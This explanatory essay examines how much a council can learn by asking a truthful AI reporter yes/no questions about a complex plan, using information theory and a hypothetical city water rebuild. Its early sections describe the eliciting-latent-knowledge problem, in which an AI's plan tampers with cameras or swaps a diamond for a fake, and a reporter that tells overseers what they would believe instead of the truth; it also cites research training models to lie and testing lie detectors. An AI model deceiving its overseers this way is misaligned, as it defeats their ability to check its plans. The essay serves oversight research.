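# How much yes/no questions can reveal about a complex plan

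## Asking a truthful AI about a plan

An AI system may propose a plan that is too long or too technical for people to check line by line. They can still ask the system questions about the plan and use the answers to decide whether to approve it. This method is attractive because they need to understand only the questions and answers, not the whole plan.

Oversight of this kind can fail because the answers are false, or because they are true but contain too little information for people to decide well. In AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to act as people intend, the problem of getting true answers is called *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. "Latent" means that the knowledge is present in the system's internal workings but does not show in what its users see. Solving ELK would still leave the separate problem of how much a person can learn from true answers.

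### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem through an imaginary building called the SmartVault. It holds a diamond and is full of sensors and actuators (devices that a computer can move or switch), which together can stop even a sophisticated robbery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators, so an AI operates them.

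This AI is built around a predictor, which takes what the camera has shown so far and a sequence of actions the vault might take, and predicts what the camera would show afterwards. People judge these predictions, a model learns to predict their judgments, and the system searches through many action sequences for one whose predicted video looks good. People can follow some of these sequences from start to finish, but many are far too complicated, so people judge the predicted video instead of the actions.

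A sequence that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond, produces as good a video as one that stops the thief, so the search does not favour keeping the real diamond. More cameras might help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues argued that extra sensors may stop working against a sophisticated enough system. They also thought it dangerous for people to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

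They suggested asking the AI. If a predictor correctly forecasts a diamond on screen *because* someone will tamper with the camera, it must represent the tampering somewhere in its workings. Suppose the owner could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get an answer based on that representation. If the answer were "no", the owner could reject the sequence without learning how the tampering worked.

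### Two kinds of reporter

The part of the system that answers questions is the *reporter*. In the simplest design, it is an extra output attached to the predictor and shares the computation the predictor uses to infer what is happening. Engineers train the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure of the right answers because a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will still answer correctly in cases that people cannot judge.

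Two different reporters would pass this training. To describe them, Christiano and colleagues supposed that the AI and the person each picture the world as a Bayes net, a network of linked facts with probabilities attached. The AI's network might have an entry for what is at each point in space. The person's network has a single entry for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

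A *direct translator* finds the diamond in the AI's entries and sets the person's entry to match. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from seeing the forecast video and the action sequence, and gives that conclusion as its answer, without using where the AI's network places the diamond. If a real diamond is on the pedestal and the camera works, both answer "yes". If the diamond is a perfect fake, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator still answers "yes".

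The two give the same answers on the training cases, so they get the same scores, and nobody can be sure which of them the training will produce. If the people who label the training cases ever make a mistake, the human simulator scores better, because it copies the mistake.

A richer training set does not obviously help. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels each case with what really happened. A reporter that imitates the watchers will now get some answers wrong. But a reporter that imitates a far more thorough watcher, one who checks for every trick a human operator could have thought of, will keep getting them right until the AI finds a trick that rests on physics no human understands. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's notice announcing the work, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map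 between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The distinction between the two reporters is still a common starting point, for example in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes training language models under a range of weaker and stronger oversight.

Nobody can yet guarantee a direct translator. An impossibility theorem from June 2026 shows that a training method cannot guarantee honesty if it relies on feedback, looks only at behaviour and has no other basis for choosing among equally capable systems. This holds even if the evaluators make no mistakes during training, provided they would make some outside it. Detecting a dishonest reporter after training is also hard. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained language models to lie and tested four lie detectors on them. Three detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.65 on a measure where guessing scores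 0.50. The fourth scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose written reasoning revealed the lie.

### Supposing the answers are true

From here on, this report assumes that someone has solved all this and that the AI comes with a *truthful reporter*, a component that answers questions according to what the AI's own model of the world contains. This assumption is generous, but it helps identify which difficulties have nothing to do with lying.

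A truthful AI can still be wrong. If its model places a water main under the wrong street, it will report the wrong street. People also still have to think of the questions to ask.

Christiano and colleagues limited themselves to *narrow elicitation*, which means getting truthful answers only to questions that people already understand and that have an unambiguous answer, so that a failure would be beyond dispute. A counterexample counts only if the AI understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows the right one. The diamond example easily meets these conditions. Everyone knows what it means for a diamond to be in a room, and if a thief has carried it off, it is clearly not there.

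The vault also contains only one thing to protect, so we can learn much of what we need to know from one question. Many plans affect more than one thing we want to protect.

### A city's water system

In a hypothetical case, an AI proposes to rebuild a city's water system over ten years, in 200 steps, and the city council must approve or reject the whole plan. The councillors have a one-line description of each step, but the forecasts behind the plan are far too long for them to read. They can question a truthful reporter, but it gives only short replies, since a long explanation would be one more document for them to check.

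| Part of the plan | Steps | What the city would do |
|---|---|---|
| Pipes | 80 | Replace 18,000 lead service lines (the pipes that join houses to the main in the street) and the oldest mains, district by district, from year one to year ten |
| Chemical treatment | 25 | Stop adding an anti-corrosion chemical in year two; change the disinfectant from chlorine to chloramine in year three |
| Pricing | 30 | Replace a flat monthly charge with a price that rises with use and varies by the hour, with discounts for poorer households |
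| Land purchases | 25 | Buy farmland around the upper reservoir and plots for two pumping stations |
| Data collection | 40 | Fit every home with a meter that records water use by the hour; use the records to find leaks and set prices |

The steps run in order of date, about twenty a year, so the different kinds of work are mixed together on the list. A few of them will matter later:

- **Step 36** ends the use of the anti-corrosion chemical, which the city does not need as long as its water is high in chlorine.
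- **Step 41** changes the disinfectant. Most of the lead pipes are still in the ground at that point.
- **Step 57** fits the first hourly meters, and residents agree to the recording by signing a form that arrives with their water bill.
- **Step 88**, in year five, brings in the new prices.
- **Step 112**, in year six, buys a farm beside the reservoir from a family who irrigate with city water. They agree to sell, a year after the new prices have made irrigation too expensive for them.

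Replacing lead service lines is fairly ordinary engineering. According to a page on the lawsuit *American Water Works Association v. EPA (Lead and Copper Rule Improvements)* by NRDC, an environmental group, a 2024 United States rule requires the lines to be removed, generally within ten years, and a trade association of water utilities is trying to block it.

The change of disinfectant also has a bad precedent. Washington, DC, switched from chlorine to chloramine in late 2000 to comply with a separate safety rule on disinfection by-products. According to DC Water, the local utility, high chlorine levels had until then formed an insoluble lead scale inside the lead pipes, which kept lead from dissolving into the water. Investigators later found that the switch had probably caused the higher lead levels that followed. *Out of Plumb*, an account of lead contamination caused by water treatment,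 reports that residents unknowingly drank contaminated water from 2001 to 2004. More than 4,000 of the homes that the utility tested had lead above 15 parts per billion, the level at which utilities must act, and a few homes and one school had levels above 5,000 parts per billion.

### The words the council needs

Here, a *plan* means a sequence of steps that an AI proposes, together with all the consequences that carrying it out would have. The council's list is therefore only a small part of the plan. The plan also includes the lead in a particular kitchen tap in year four and what happens to the farming family after they move.

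A *predicate* is the property a question asks about. In "Does step 88 harm anyone?" the predicate is "harms someone". The council can ask about step 89 with the same predicate, or ask about step 88 with a different one, such as "raises the average bill".

A *short answer* is a reply chosen from a small set fixed in advance, such as yes/no, yes/no/unclear, or a number from 1 to 10. "Short" refers to the size of the set, not the number of words, so "only in dry summers" doesn't count unless it was one of the permitted replies.

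A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. A fair coin toss gives one bit. Shannon credited the word, a contraction of "binary digit", to J. W. Tukey in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the paper that founded information theory. If the councillors are already nearly certain that the plan will raise water bills, a "yes" gives them much less than one bit. The *entropy* of an answer is the average information it gives, with each possible reply weighted by its probability.

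Finally, there are two ways to ask about the same worry. A *step question* is about one step taken alone, with the rest of the city left as it is today: "Would step 41, taken alone, make the water in any home unsafe to drink?" A *whole-plan question* is about the result of all the steps together: "If the city carries out all 200 steps, will the water in any home become unsafe to drink during the ten years?" The predicate is the same in both, but the answers can differ.

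Even with a truthful reporter, the council faces three limits. Each short answer carries little information, but the plan could turn out in an enormous number of ways. Words such as "harm" and "consent" are *vague*, meaning that knowing all the other facts sometimes doesn't settle whether they apply. Finally, steps that are acceptable individually can be harmful together.

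## How much information a set of short answers can carry

Suppose the council may ask ten yes/no questions about the water plan. Each question has two possible answers, so the council can receive at most 2^10, or 1,024, different sets of answers, however well it chooses the questions. It cannot tell apart two outcomes that would produce the same set.

### Counting the sets of answers

A yes/no question divides the plan's possible outcomes into two groups, those for which the true answer is "yes" and those for which it is "no". The council learns only which group contains the real outcome. A second question can split each group in two, making at most four. Each further question at most doubles the number of groups, so k questions can separate the outcomes into at most 2ᵏ groups, or 1,024 for ten questions.

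The council could also choose each question based on earlier answers. If it hears that bills will rise, it might ask next about poorer households, and otherwise about lead. *Twenty (simple) questions* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2016) describes such a strategy as a *decision tree*, which forks at each question and has one end point for each conclusion. A tree ten questions deep has room for 1,023 different questions, but only 1,024 end points. Choosing questions along the way therefore helps the council avoid useless ones, but ten answers still can't distinguish more than 1,024 conclusions.

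Allowing more replies to each question raises the maximum number of plans the answers can distinguish. If each question has m possible replies, k questions can sort the plans into at most mᵏ groups. A beam balance has three possible results (left side heavier, right side heavier, or level), so three weighings can find one heavy coin among 27.

### Questions as partitions

Philosophers and linguists also describe questions as ways of dividing possibilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, C. L. Hamblin proposed in 1973 that a question sets up a choice among the statements that count as its answers. Groenendijk and Stokhof (1990), in *Partitioning Logical Space*, add that the complete answers must exclude one another and together cover every way the world could be. A division with no overlaps, gaps or empty groups is called a *partition*.

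To combine two questions, we take every non-empty overlap between a group from one and a group from the other. "Will the average bill rise?" and "Will any household pay more than it does today?" make three groups instead of four, because the average cannot rise unless somebody pays more. So k yes/no questions make at most 2ᵏ groups, and usually fewer.

Nobody learns anything from a question with a single group, such as "Will bills either rise or not rise?" The opposite extreme is the question that puts every possible outcome in its own group, which Groenendijk and Stokhof phrase as "What is the world like?" They also show that any question with more than one group can be built out of yes/no questions. So in principle, the council can still inquire into any subject under a rule that allows only yes/no questions, but it will need more of them.

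Some ordinary questions don't fit this picture well, such as "If there is a drought, will the city ration water?" If there is no drought, it is hard to say what the complete true answer is. On one natural reading, "if there is a drought, it will" and "if there is a drought, it won't" are then both true, so the groups overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a newer theory, inquisitive semantics, which handles such cases by identifying a question with all the statements that would settle it. The counting argument doesn't depend on which theory is right. As long as the reporter would give exactly one reply for each possible outcome, we can sort the outcomes by reply, and there can't be more groups than permitted replies.

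### Ten answers about the water plan

The plan's outcome could vary in, say, 40 yes/no respects, eight for each of its five parts. One might be whether lead in any home rises above the legal limit, and another whether the hourly meters halve the water lost to leaks. If the 40 respects are independent, so that knowing some of them doesn't help in guessing the others, there are 2⁴⁰ possible outcomes, or about 1.1 trillion.

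Ten yes/no answers separate these outcomes into at most 1,024 groups. If the council asks directly about ten of the 40 respects, each group contains 2³⁰ outcomes, a little over a billion, which differ only in the other 30 respects. Less direct questions, such as whether an odd number of the first 20 things will happen, would group the outcomes differently, but the groups would be just as large on average.

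| Permitted replies | Most bits per answer | Most groups after ten answers | Fewest answers that can always single out one of 2⁴⁰ outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 1 | 1,024 | 40 |
| Yes/no/unclear | 1.58 | 59,049 | 26 |
| A number from 1 to 10 | 3.32 | 10 billion | 13 |

An answer on a scale from 1 to 10 carries the full 3.32 bits only if all ten numbers were equally likely beforehand. If the council asks how safe each step is and already expects every score to be a nine or a ten, it gets at most one bit from each answer.

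### Why most safety questions yield less than a bit

Shannon gave the general formula. If the possible replies have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the entropy of the answer in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

A reply with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, which is the number of times 1 must be halved to reach p. A reply with probability one quarter therefore carries two bits. The entropy of a yes/no question, meaning the average information in its answer, is highest, at one bit, when both answers are equally likely, and falls to zero when the asker is already certain of the answer.

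People who check a plan for safety mostly ask about things they do not expect. Suppose a councillor asks whether a certain step, taken alone, would make any home's water unsafe to drink, and beforehand gives a "yes" a 1% chance. A "no" then carries log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.0145 bits, and a "yes" carries log₂(1/0.01), or about 6.64 bits. The average is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.08 bits. With a 10% chance of "yes" the average would be 0.47 bits, and with a 0.1% chance it would be 0.011 bits.

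If the chance of a "yes" is 1% for each of the 200 steps, the council gets at most about 16 bits from asking this question about all of them. If the answers are independent, there is a 13% chance that all 200 will be "no".

The low average hides a large difference between the two answers. A "no" rules out only something that already seemed very unlikely to the councillor, while a "yes" rules out 99% of what had seemed possible, as much as six or seven evenly balanced questions would. The question is worth asking because of the small chance of a "yes".

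Bits also measure only how much an answer narrows the possibilities, not how much it matters. Shannon designed his theory for telephone and telegraph engineers, and he treated the meaning of messages as irrelevant to their problem. If the council thinks the new pumping station is equally likely to be green or grey, learning the colour gives it one bit, about twelve times the average information from the question about unsafe water.

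### Asking better questions

The council could learn more from each answer by choosing questions for which yes and no are closer to equally likely. Shannon gives an example with four letters, which we can treat as four possible sites for a pumping station. Sites A, B, C and D have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so the entropy is 1.75 bits. If the council asks "Is it A?", "Is it B?" and "Is it C?" in that order, stopping at the first yes, it needs one question half the time, two a quarter of the time and three the remaining quarter, for an average of exactly 1.75 questions.

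Dagan and colleagues set out the standard result that identifying something with yes/no questions takes at least H questions on average, where H is the entropy, and that the best strategy always takes fewer than H + 1. The best strategy's average is rarely exactly H.

The best questions may be impossible to put into sensible words, because the best strategy can group any outcomes together, whether or not they have anything in common. Dagan and colleagues found that for n possible outcomes, a set of about 1.25ⁿ questions is enough for a player to play perfectly whatever the probabilities are, and that for infinitely many values of n, no much smaller set is enough. For 100 outcomes, that is roughly five billion questions. Filmus and Mehalel (2021), in *Optimal sets of questions for Twenty Questions*, determined the number needed for every n and extended the earlier results to questions with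 more than two possible answers, which require even larger sets.

Simple questions do nearly as well if the outcomes have a natural order, as prices or dates do. Dagan and colleagues proved that a player who asks only "Is it less than c?" and "Is it exactly c?" can find the outcome in at most H + 1 questions on average. For 100 outcomes, there are only about 200 such questions.

A plan has many separate consequences, though, and simple questions about them can take far more questions than necessary. Suppose each of the 40 respects is an independent risk with a 1% chance. The entropy of the whole outcome is only about 3.2 bits, so a council asking ideal questions would settle all 40 in fewer than 4.3 questions on average. A council that asks about one risk at a time needs 40 questions. To use fewer, it would have to combine risks in each question and understand the combinations.

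### When people misread the answers

The reporter is truthful, but listeners can still misunderstand its answers. A councillor may lose track of a double negative, or think a question about the whole city is about one district, and so form a false belief from a true answer. We can treat these misunderstandings as *noise*, the engineering term for random errors between sender and receiver.

Suppose the councillors misread one answer in ten, at random. They get much less than nine tenths of the information, because they do not know which answers they have misread. Shannon gave the example of a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and flips 1% of them at random. On average 990 digits a second arrive correctly, but the receiver gets 919 bits of information a second. If the line flipped half of the digits, the receiver would get no information, because tossing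 a coin would produce as many correct digits.

The information lost to errors is the listener's remaining uncertainty about the true answer after hearing the answer given. With 10% errors, this is the entropy of a 10% chance, or 0.47 bits, so each answer carries at most 0.53 bits. The council therefore needs at least 76 answers (40 ÷ 0.53, rounded up) to learn 40 bits.

Shannon also proved that a sender transmitting at any rate below this limit can make errors as rare as they like without slowing down further. Above the limit, some errors are unavoidable. The proof relies on coding long messages, so a council with only 40 bits to learn should expect to need more than 76 answers.

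Asking every question several times and taking the majority answer is a wasteful way to correct for wrong answers. If the council asks about each of the 40 respects once, it has only a 1.5% chance of getting them all right. Asking three times each, or 120 questions, raises the chance to about 32%, and asking five times each, or 200 questions, raises it to only 71%.

Misreading also makes a rare "yes" unreliable. With a 1% chance of "yes" and 10% of answers misread, the average information in the safety question falls from 0.08 bits to about 0.025. When a councillor reads an answer as "yes", it really was "yes" only one time in twelve, because misread "no" answers are much more common than real warnings. Repeating the question is worthwhile here. If the mistakes are independent, a second "yes" raises the chance that the danger is real to 45%, and a third raises it to 88%. The council can repeat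 only the few questions that seem to have produced a warning.

### Twenty questions with wrong answers

Mathematicians have studied a more exact version of this problem as a guessing game. In 1961 Alfréd Rényi described a game in which a given percentage of the yes/no answers are wrong, perhaps because the player who answers "misunderstands the question or does not know certain facts". Stanisław Ulam, apparently without knowing of Rényi's game, later proposed a similar one in which one player thinks of a number between one and a million and another has to find it. If every answer is correct, twenty questions are enough, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. Ulam asked how many questions the player would need if one or two answers could be lies. *Searching games with errors* (Pelc, 2002) surveys later research and calls both versions the *Rényi–Ulam game*.

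The main result is a limit that Elwyn Berlekamp proved, and we can get it by extending the earlier count. Suppose that at most one of n answers is wrong. The error can fall in any of n places or not happen at all, which makes n + 1 possibilities for each number the first player might be thinking of. Two different numbers must never lead to the same list of answers, or the questioner could not tell them apart. So with M possible numbers there must be room for M × (n + 1) different lists, and there are only 2ⁿ lists:

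M × (n + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ

If up to two answers can be wrong, we replace n + 1 with 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2, where the last term counts the possible pairs of wrong answers. Allowing a third error adds a term for the possible triples, and so on. The limit holds even if the questioner chooses each question after hearing the previous answer.

A good questioning strategy usually reaches this limit or comes very close. Pelc reports that finding one of 2²⁰ numbers takes 25 questions if one answer may be wrong, 29 if two may be, 33 if three may be and 37 if four may be.

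*A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives an easy way to win in 25 questions. The questioner writes the numbers in binary and asks about each of the 20 digits. One number then fits all the answers, and 20 others fit all but one. The questioner can find the right number with five more questions that divide these 21 candidates suitably. The same method works for the water plan's 2⁴⁰ outcomes. After 40 questions the council has 41 candidates left, and it needs six more questions to decide among them, for a total of 46.

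That is far fewer than 76, because one mistake in the whole conversation is a much milder problem than a mistake in every tenth answer. If the number of errors grows with the number of questions, the search can even become impossible. Pelc describes a version in which a fixed share of the answers may be wrong, wherever the errors do the most damage. The questioner can still succeed if that share is below one third. At one third or more, no strategy works if there are at least five possibilities. If the questioner must choose every question in advance, the share has to stay below about a quarter.

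In this version, asking about one respect at a time is also a mistake. With 40 respects, at least one gets no more than a fortieth of the questions. If a tenth of all answers may be wrong, every answer about that respect may be wrong, however many questions the council asks. Questions that cover several respects at once avoid this weakness, but people are more likely to misread them.

Real misunderstandings are often not random either. A councillor who believes that "lead-free" means "below the legal limit" will make the same mistake each time the word comes up, so repeating the question doesn't help. With this kind of fixed fault in mind, Pelc studied a game in which the questioner may not repeat a question or ask its opposite. If only one answer can be wrong and there are more than three possibilities, the questioner needs no more questions than when repeats are allowed, since different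 questions can replace the repeated ones. But a misunderstood word can spoil the answer to every question that uses it, and then the council has to find the mistake before it can correct for it.

### Does a plan really have so many outcomes?

The counting is correct, but we can conclude from it that ten answers are too few only if the plan has many possible outcomes, the council has no prior knowledge that links one consequence with another, and the outcomes differ in ways that people care about.

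The outcomes of a plan that replaces 18,000 lead service lines can easily differ in more than forty respects. If we ask only whether each of 18,000 homes will have unsafe water at some point, there are 2¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of answers, a number more than 5,000 digits long. Most of these combinations are very unlikely, so the count exaggerates how much there is to learn. But even if each home has only a 1% chance of unsafe water, independently of the rest, the entropy is about 1,450 bits. Identifying the outcome would then take at least about 1,450 yes/no questions on average, which is more than anyone is going to ask.

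### What the council already knows

That depends heavily on the homes being independent. They share a treatment works, so a treatment failure may affect thousands of them at once.

Shannon showed that the entropy of two things together is never more than the sum of their separate entropies, and equals the sum only if they are independent. The joint entropy is the entropy of the first plus the uncertainty that remains about the second once we know the first. Suppose the council thinks lead levels are equally likely to rise or fall in the north of the city, and likewise in the south. If the two are independent, learning both answers takes two bits. If the council knows that they move in the same direction 90% of the time, the answer about the north leaves only 0.47 bits to learn about the south, and the total is 1.47 bits.

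The saving is large when there are many consequences. If the 40 respects are arranged in a row, and each is equally likely to go either way on its own but matches the one before it 90% of the time, the total falls from 40 bits to about 19. If neighbours match 99% of the time, it falls to about four, and ten good questions would usually be more than enough.

Shannon found the same thing in written English, where he estimated that spelling and word patterns determine about half of what we write. One of his methods was to delete letters from a passage and have someone try to restore them, which works only if that person knows English. Likewise, the digits of π need to be sent only to someone who cannot calculate them. The links between a plan's consequences also reduce the number of questions only for someone who knows about them. A water engineer can fill in many of the consequences after a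 few answers, while a councillor without the training has to ask about each one.

Being wrong about the links can also increase the number of questions needed. In the pumping station example, the council asked about site A first because A seemed the likeliest. Suppose the true probabilities are 1/8 for A, 1/8 for B, 1/4 for C and 1/2 for D. Asking in the same order would then take 2.625 questions on average, while a council with no opinion about the sites could have split them into pairs and needed only two.

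A council is worse off skipping a question because it thinks it can infer the answer than asking extra questions, which still lead to the right answer. In Washington, anyone who assumed that a change made for safety was safe in every respect would not have asked about lead. The SmartVault's search could likewise find the unusual plans in which the screen can show a diamond when there is none in the room. Prior knowledge is therefore most reliable for plans that resemble ones people have carried out before.

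### Which differences matter

People do not care about every difference between outcomes. The council, for example, does not care which of two identical pumps goes into which station, or whether a crew digs up a street on a Monday or a Tuesday. These details increase the entropy of the plan, but the council does not need to know them.

Groenendijk and Stokhof's partitions make this precise. One question includes another if every complete answer to the first also settles the second. The council needs only a set of questions fine enough to include the ones it cares about, and doesn't have to ask what the whole world will be like. If five of the 40 respects would decide its vote, five yes/no answers are enough. They divide the outcomes into 32 groups of about 34 billion each, and all the outcomes in a group would lead to the same vote.

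The council has to know which five respects those are, and different residents may choose different ones. A household with a lead pipe cares about its own tap and the farming family cares about its land, so a list that covers everyone's concerns could be very long. But the council only has to approve or reject the plan, not describe the city's future to each resident. That is a one-bit decision, so the council needs a partition with only two groups.

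## When one answer is enough to decide

The council could try to settle its vote with a single question: "Would we approve this plan if we understood everything that would follow from it?" With the true answer, the council would know how to vote without knowing which of the trillion possible outcomes was coming. The main objection to the counting argument is that, although the number of answers limits how much the council can learn about the plan, people can often decide well while knowing very little. For example, someone can usually decide whether to drive a car by asking a trusted mechanic if it is safe, even though they learn almost nothing about the brakes.

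### What an answer is worth

In his 1966 paper "Information Value Theory", the engineer Ronald Howard measured information by how much it improves a decision. The value of an answer is the result we expect if we decide after hearing it, minus the result we expect if we decide now, so an answer that could not change the decision has no value.

Suppose the councillors value the water plan at $100 million if the water stays safe and at −$400 million if it becomes unsafe in any home. Rejecting the plan is worth zero, and they think there is a 10% chance of unsafe water. If they approve the plan without asking, they can expect 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400, or $50 million. If they first ask whether any home's water will become unsafe, they will approve after a "no" and reject after a "yes", and can expect 0.9 × 100, or $90 million. The answer is worth $40 million, although it carries only 0.47 bits. Learning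 the colour of the new pumping station would give them a full bit but would be worth nothing, because they would vote the same way whatever the colour.

| Chance of unsafe water | Bits in the answer | Expected result without asking | Expected result after asking | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | $95 million | $99 million | $4 million |
| 10% | 0.47 | $50 million | $90 million | $40 million |
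| 20% | 0.72 | $0 | $80 million | $80 million |
| 50% | 1 | $0 | $50 million | $50 million |

The answer gives the most information when the chance of unsafe water is 50%, but it is most useful at 20%, where the council has equally good reasons to approve and to reject the plan. At 50%, the council would reject the plan without the answer, so only a "no" would change its vote.

These figures assume that the reporter is never wrong. In *Value of Information*, a lecture for engineering students, Gross calls an expert's information perfect if it is always correct, and compares such an expert to a clairvoyant. A truthful reporter can still be wrong. If it misses a quarter of the dangers but never raises a false alarm, its answer in the 10% case is worth $30 million instead of $40 million.

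We can also compare questions without assigning a value to any outcome. If the answer to one question also tells the council the answer to another, the first question is worth at least as much in every decision, because the council can ignore the extra detail. If neither answer gives the other, which question is worth more depends on the decision. The statistician David Blackwell proved a more general version of this in the early 1950s that also covers unreliable answers.

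A yes/no question is enough for the council's vote if it puts every outcome the council would accept in one group and every outcome it would reject in the other. Rodriguez Dominguez (2026) proves a general form of this condition in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*. We can work out an outcome's value from a coarse description only if all outcomes that fit the description have the same value. If two of them differ in value, any estimate based on the description will be off by at least half the difference for at least one of them. For example, an outcome worth $100 million and one that costs $400 million might both fit the description "bills rise by less than a tenth", and any single estimate would be off by at least $250 million for one of them.

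### One question about a thousand harms

The council could list every harm that would make it reject the plan, such as lead above the legal limit in any home or a hospital without water for a day. It could then ask a *pooled question*, a single yes/no question about whether any of them will happen. If the plan will cause none of 1,000 listed harms, one "no" rules them all out.

Pooled questions work like pooled blood tests. During the Second World War, the United States tested draftees for syphilis. *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations* (Dorfman, 1943) proposed mixing blood from several men and testing the mixture. A negative result clears the whole group, and after a positive result the laboratory tests each man separately.

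If a proportion p of the men have the disease and each group contains n men, the average number of tests per man is

1/n + 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The first term is each man's share of the group test, and the rest is the chance that his group will need retesting. With 1% of men infected and groups of 11, the total is about 0.2 tests per man, 80% fewer than testing each man separately. The reduction shrinks as the disease becomes more common. Dorfman calculated that the best group size would reduce the number of tests by 28% if 15% of the men were infected, and by only 1% if 30% were.

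Mathematicians now call this *group testing* and have found better ways to follow up a positive result. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) describes a method that repeatedly halves the group. After a "yes" about all 1,000 harms, the council asks about 500 of them. It continues with those 500 if the answer is "yes", and otherwise with the other 500, which must then contain a harm. Ten of these questions narrow the list to a single harm, so the council needs 11 questions in all, while asking about each harm separately could take 1,000.

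The council can reject the plan after the first "yes", but if it identifies the harm, it can send the plan back for repair. If there are several harms, it can remove each one from the list as it finds it and ask about the rest. Finding five harms this way takes at most 56 questions. That is close to the best possible, because there are about 8 trillion ways to choose five harms out of 1,000, and distinguishing them takes at least 43 yes/no answers. Aldridge and colleagues report that pooling no longer guarantees fewer questions than checking each item separately once 36.9% of the items are defective. That limit doesn't matter here, because the council wouldn't need an efficient way to examine a plan with 369 serious harms.

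One of Dorfman's two conditions for pooling to be worthwhile is that defects must be rare. If each of the 1,000 harms had an independent 1% chance of happening, the chance of a "no" to the pooled question would be about one in 23,000, and the council would learn almost nothing from a "yes". With a pool of 69 such harms, "yes" and "no" would be about equally likely. For the same to be true of all 1,000, each harm would need a chance of only about 0.07%. This is why the list should leave out minor harms. Ten years of digging up streets will certainly make somebody late for work, so including that harm would make the answer "yes" for every plan.

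The other condition is that testing a group must be easier than testing its members separately. Blood samples meet this condition up to a point, but Aldridge and colleagues note that too much healthy blood could dilute the signs of disease until the test misses them. A truthful reporter doesn't have this problem, because a single harm on the list makes the answer "yes", however long the list is. The council's work is to write the list and agree on it.

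The list is much easier to write because it can name results without their causes. In Washington, asking whether lead in any home would rise above 15 parts per billion would have been enough, even if nobody knew about the scale inside the pipes, provided the reporter's model included that chemistry. Pooling the plan's steps is less safe than pooling its results, because steps that are harmless separately can cause harm together.

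A list still covers only the harms that somebody thought of. The council could add a final item, "or anything else that we would consider serious enough to reject the plan". But that item covers everything else on the list, so the council is back to asking whether it would approve the plan.

### The difficulty moves into the question

For that question to work, the reporter has to know which outcomes the council would accept. A plan with only three uncertain consequences (whether lead levels rise, whether bills rise, and whether a family loses its farm) has eight possible outcomes. To state its standard completely, the council would have to mark each outcome "accept" or "reject". There are 2⁸, or 256, ways to do this, so telling the reporter which one the council has chosen takes eight bits.

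N possible outcomes allow 2ᴺ different yes/no predicates, so specifying an arbitrary one takes N bits. With 40 uncertain respects, N is 2⁴⁰, so the council would have to supply about 1.1 trillion bits, or 137 gigabytes, to get a one-bit answer. Each word from a vocabulary of 65,536 carries at most 16 bits, so nearly all of these predicates would take a question about 69 billion words long.

The council doesn't know how the plan will turn out, and the reporter, who does, doesn't know what the council wants. One of them has to inform the other, and describing an outcome takes far fewer yes/no answers than describing an arbitrary standard. The reporter could identify the outcome in 40 answers, and the council could then apply its standard itself.

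Ordinary questions about the plan can also make the final, decisive question shorter. Each evenly balanced answer halves the number of outcomes left, and the final question has to sort only those. After 30 answers, 1,024 outcomes are left, so the final question needs 1,024 bits, or about 64 words. A council with a complicated standard would therefore do better to ask a few dozen ordinary questions first than to try to fit the whole standard into one question.

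Real standards are much simpler than arbitrary ones, though. If each of the 40 respects is a possible harm, the number of bits needed depends on what we assume about how the council judges them:

| Assumption about the council's standard | Bits needed to state it |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1 trillion |
| An additional harm never makes a plan more acceptable | At least 138 billion |
| Each harm has a weight from 0 to 9, and the council rejects the plan if the total passes a cut-off | At most about 141 |
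| The council rejects the plan if any harm on a chosen list occurs | 40 |

The second assumption does surprisingly little to shorten the description of what the council would accept. There are about 138 billion outcomes with exactly 20 of the 40 harms, and none of them can be made from another just by adding harms, so the council could accept or reject each one independently without violating the assumption. Assuming that harms simply add up shortens the description much more, because the council then never has to consider them in combination. A council that would accept higher bills or the loss of the farm, but not both, might need a longer description.

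### How shared concepts shorten the question

People rarely need to specify even 40 bits. The question "Will the plan seriously harm anyone?" is six words long, but it sorts every possible outcome except borderline cases. It can be this short because the reporter has already learned what people mean by harm, so the council only has to identify that concept. Picking one concept out of a million takes just 20 bits.

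But the reporter and the council must mean the same thing by "harm". Suppose the reporter has learned 1,000 slightly different concepts that the word could refer to, all equally likely. Under only some of them, losing a farm for a fair price is a harm. The council then needs to supply about ten more bits to select the right concept. It could do this by judging examples, and each case that is a harm under half of the remaining concepts would eliminate half of them. However, if two concepts give the same answer in every case the council can judge, examples can't separate them. The direct translator and the human simulator were hard to tell apart for the same reason, but here the problem arises even though the reporter is honest.

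A small mismatch between the reporter's concept and the council's may not matter for an ordinary plan, because similar concepts usually lead to the same answer. It matters more if the AI searched through many plans for one that would pass. Such a search favours plans that pass under the reporter's concept, even if they fail under the council's.

*Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (Nixon, 2026) offers one way to measure how much existing knowledge reduces the communication needed when an AI sends messages to a person, such as answers about a plan. In this model, a sender follows the same series of events as a receiver with less memory. Each groups together histories it cannot tell apart, and the sender makes finer distinctions. The sender has to convey its intent, which includes its beliefs, its choice of action and the result it expects.

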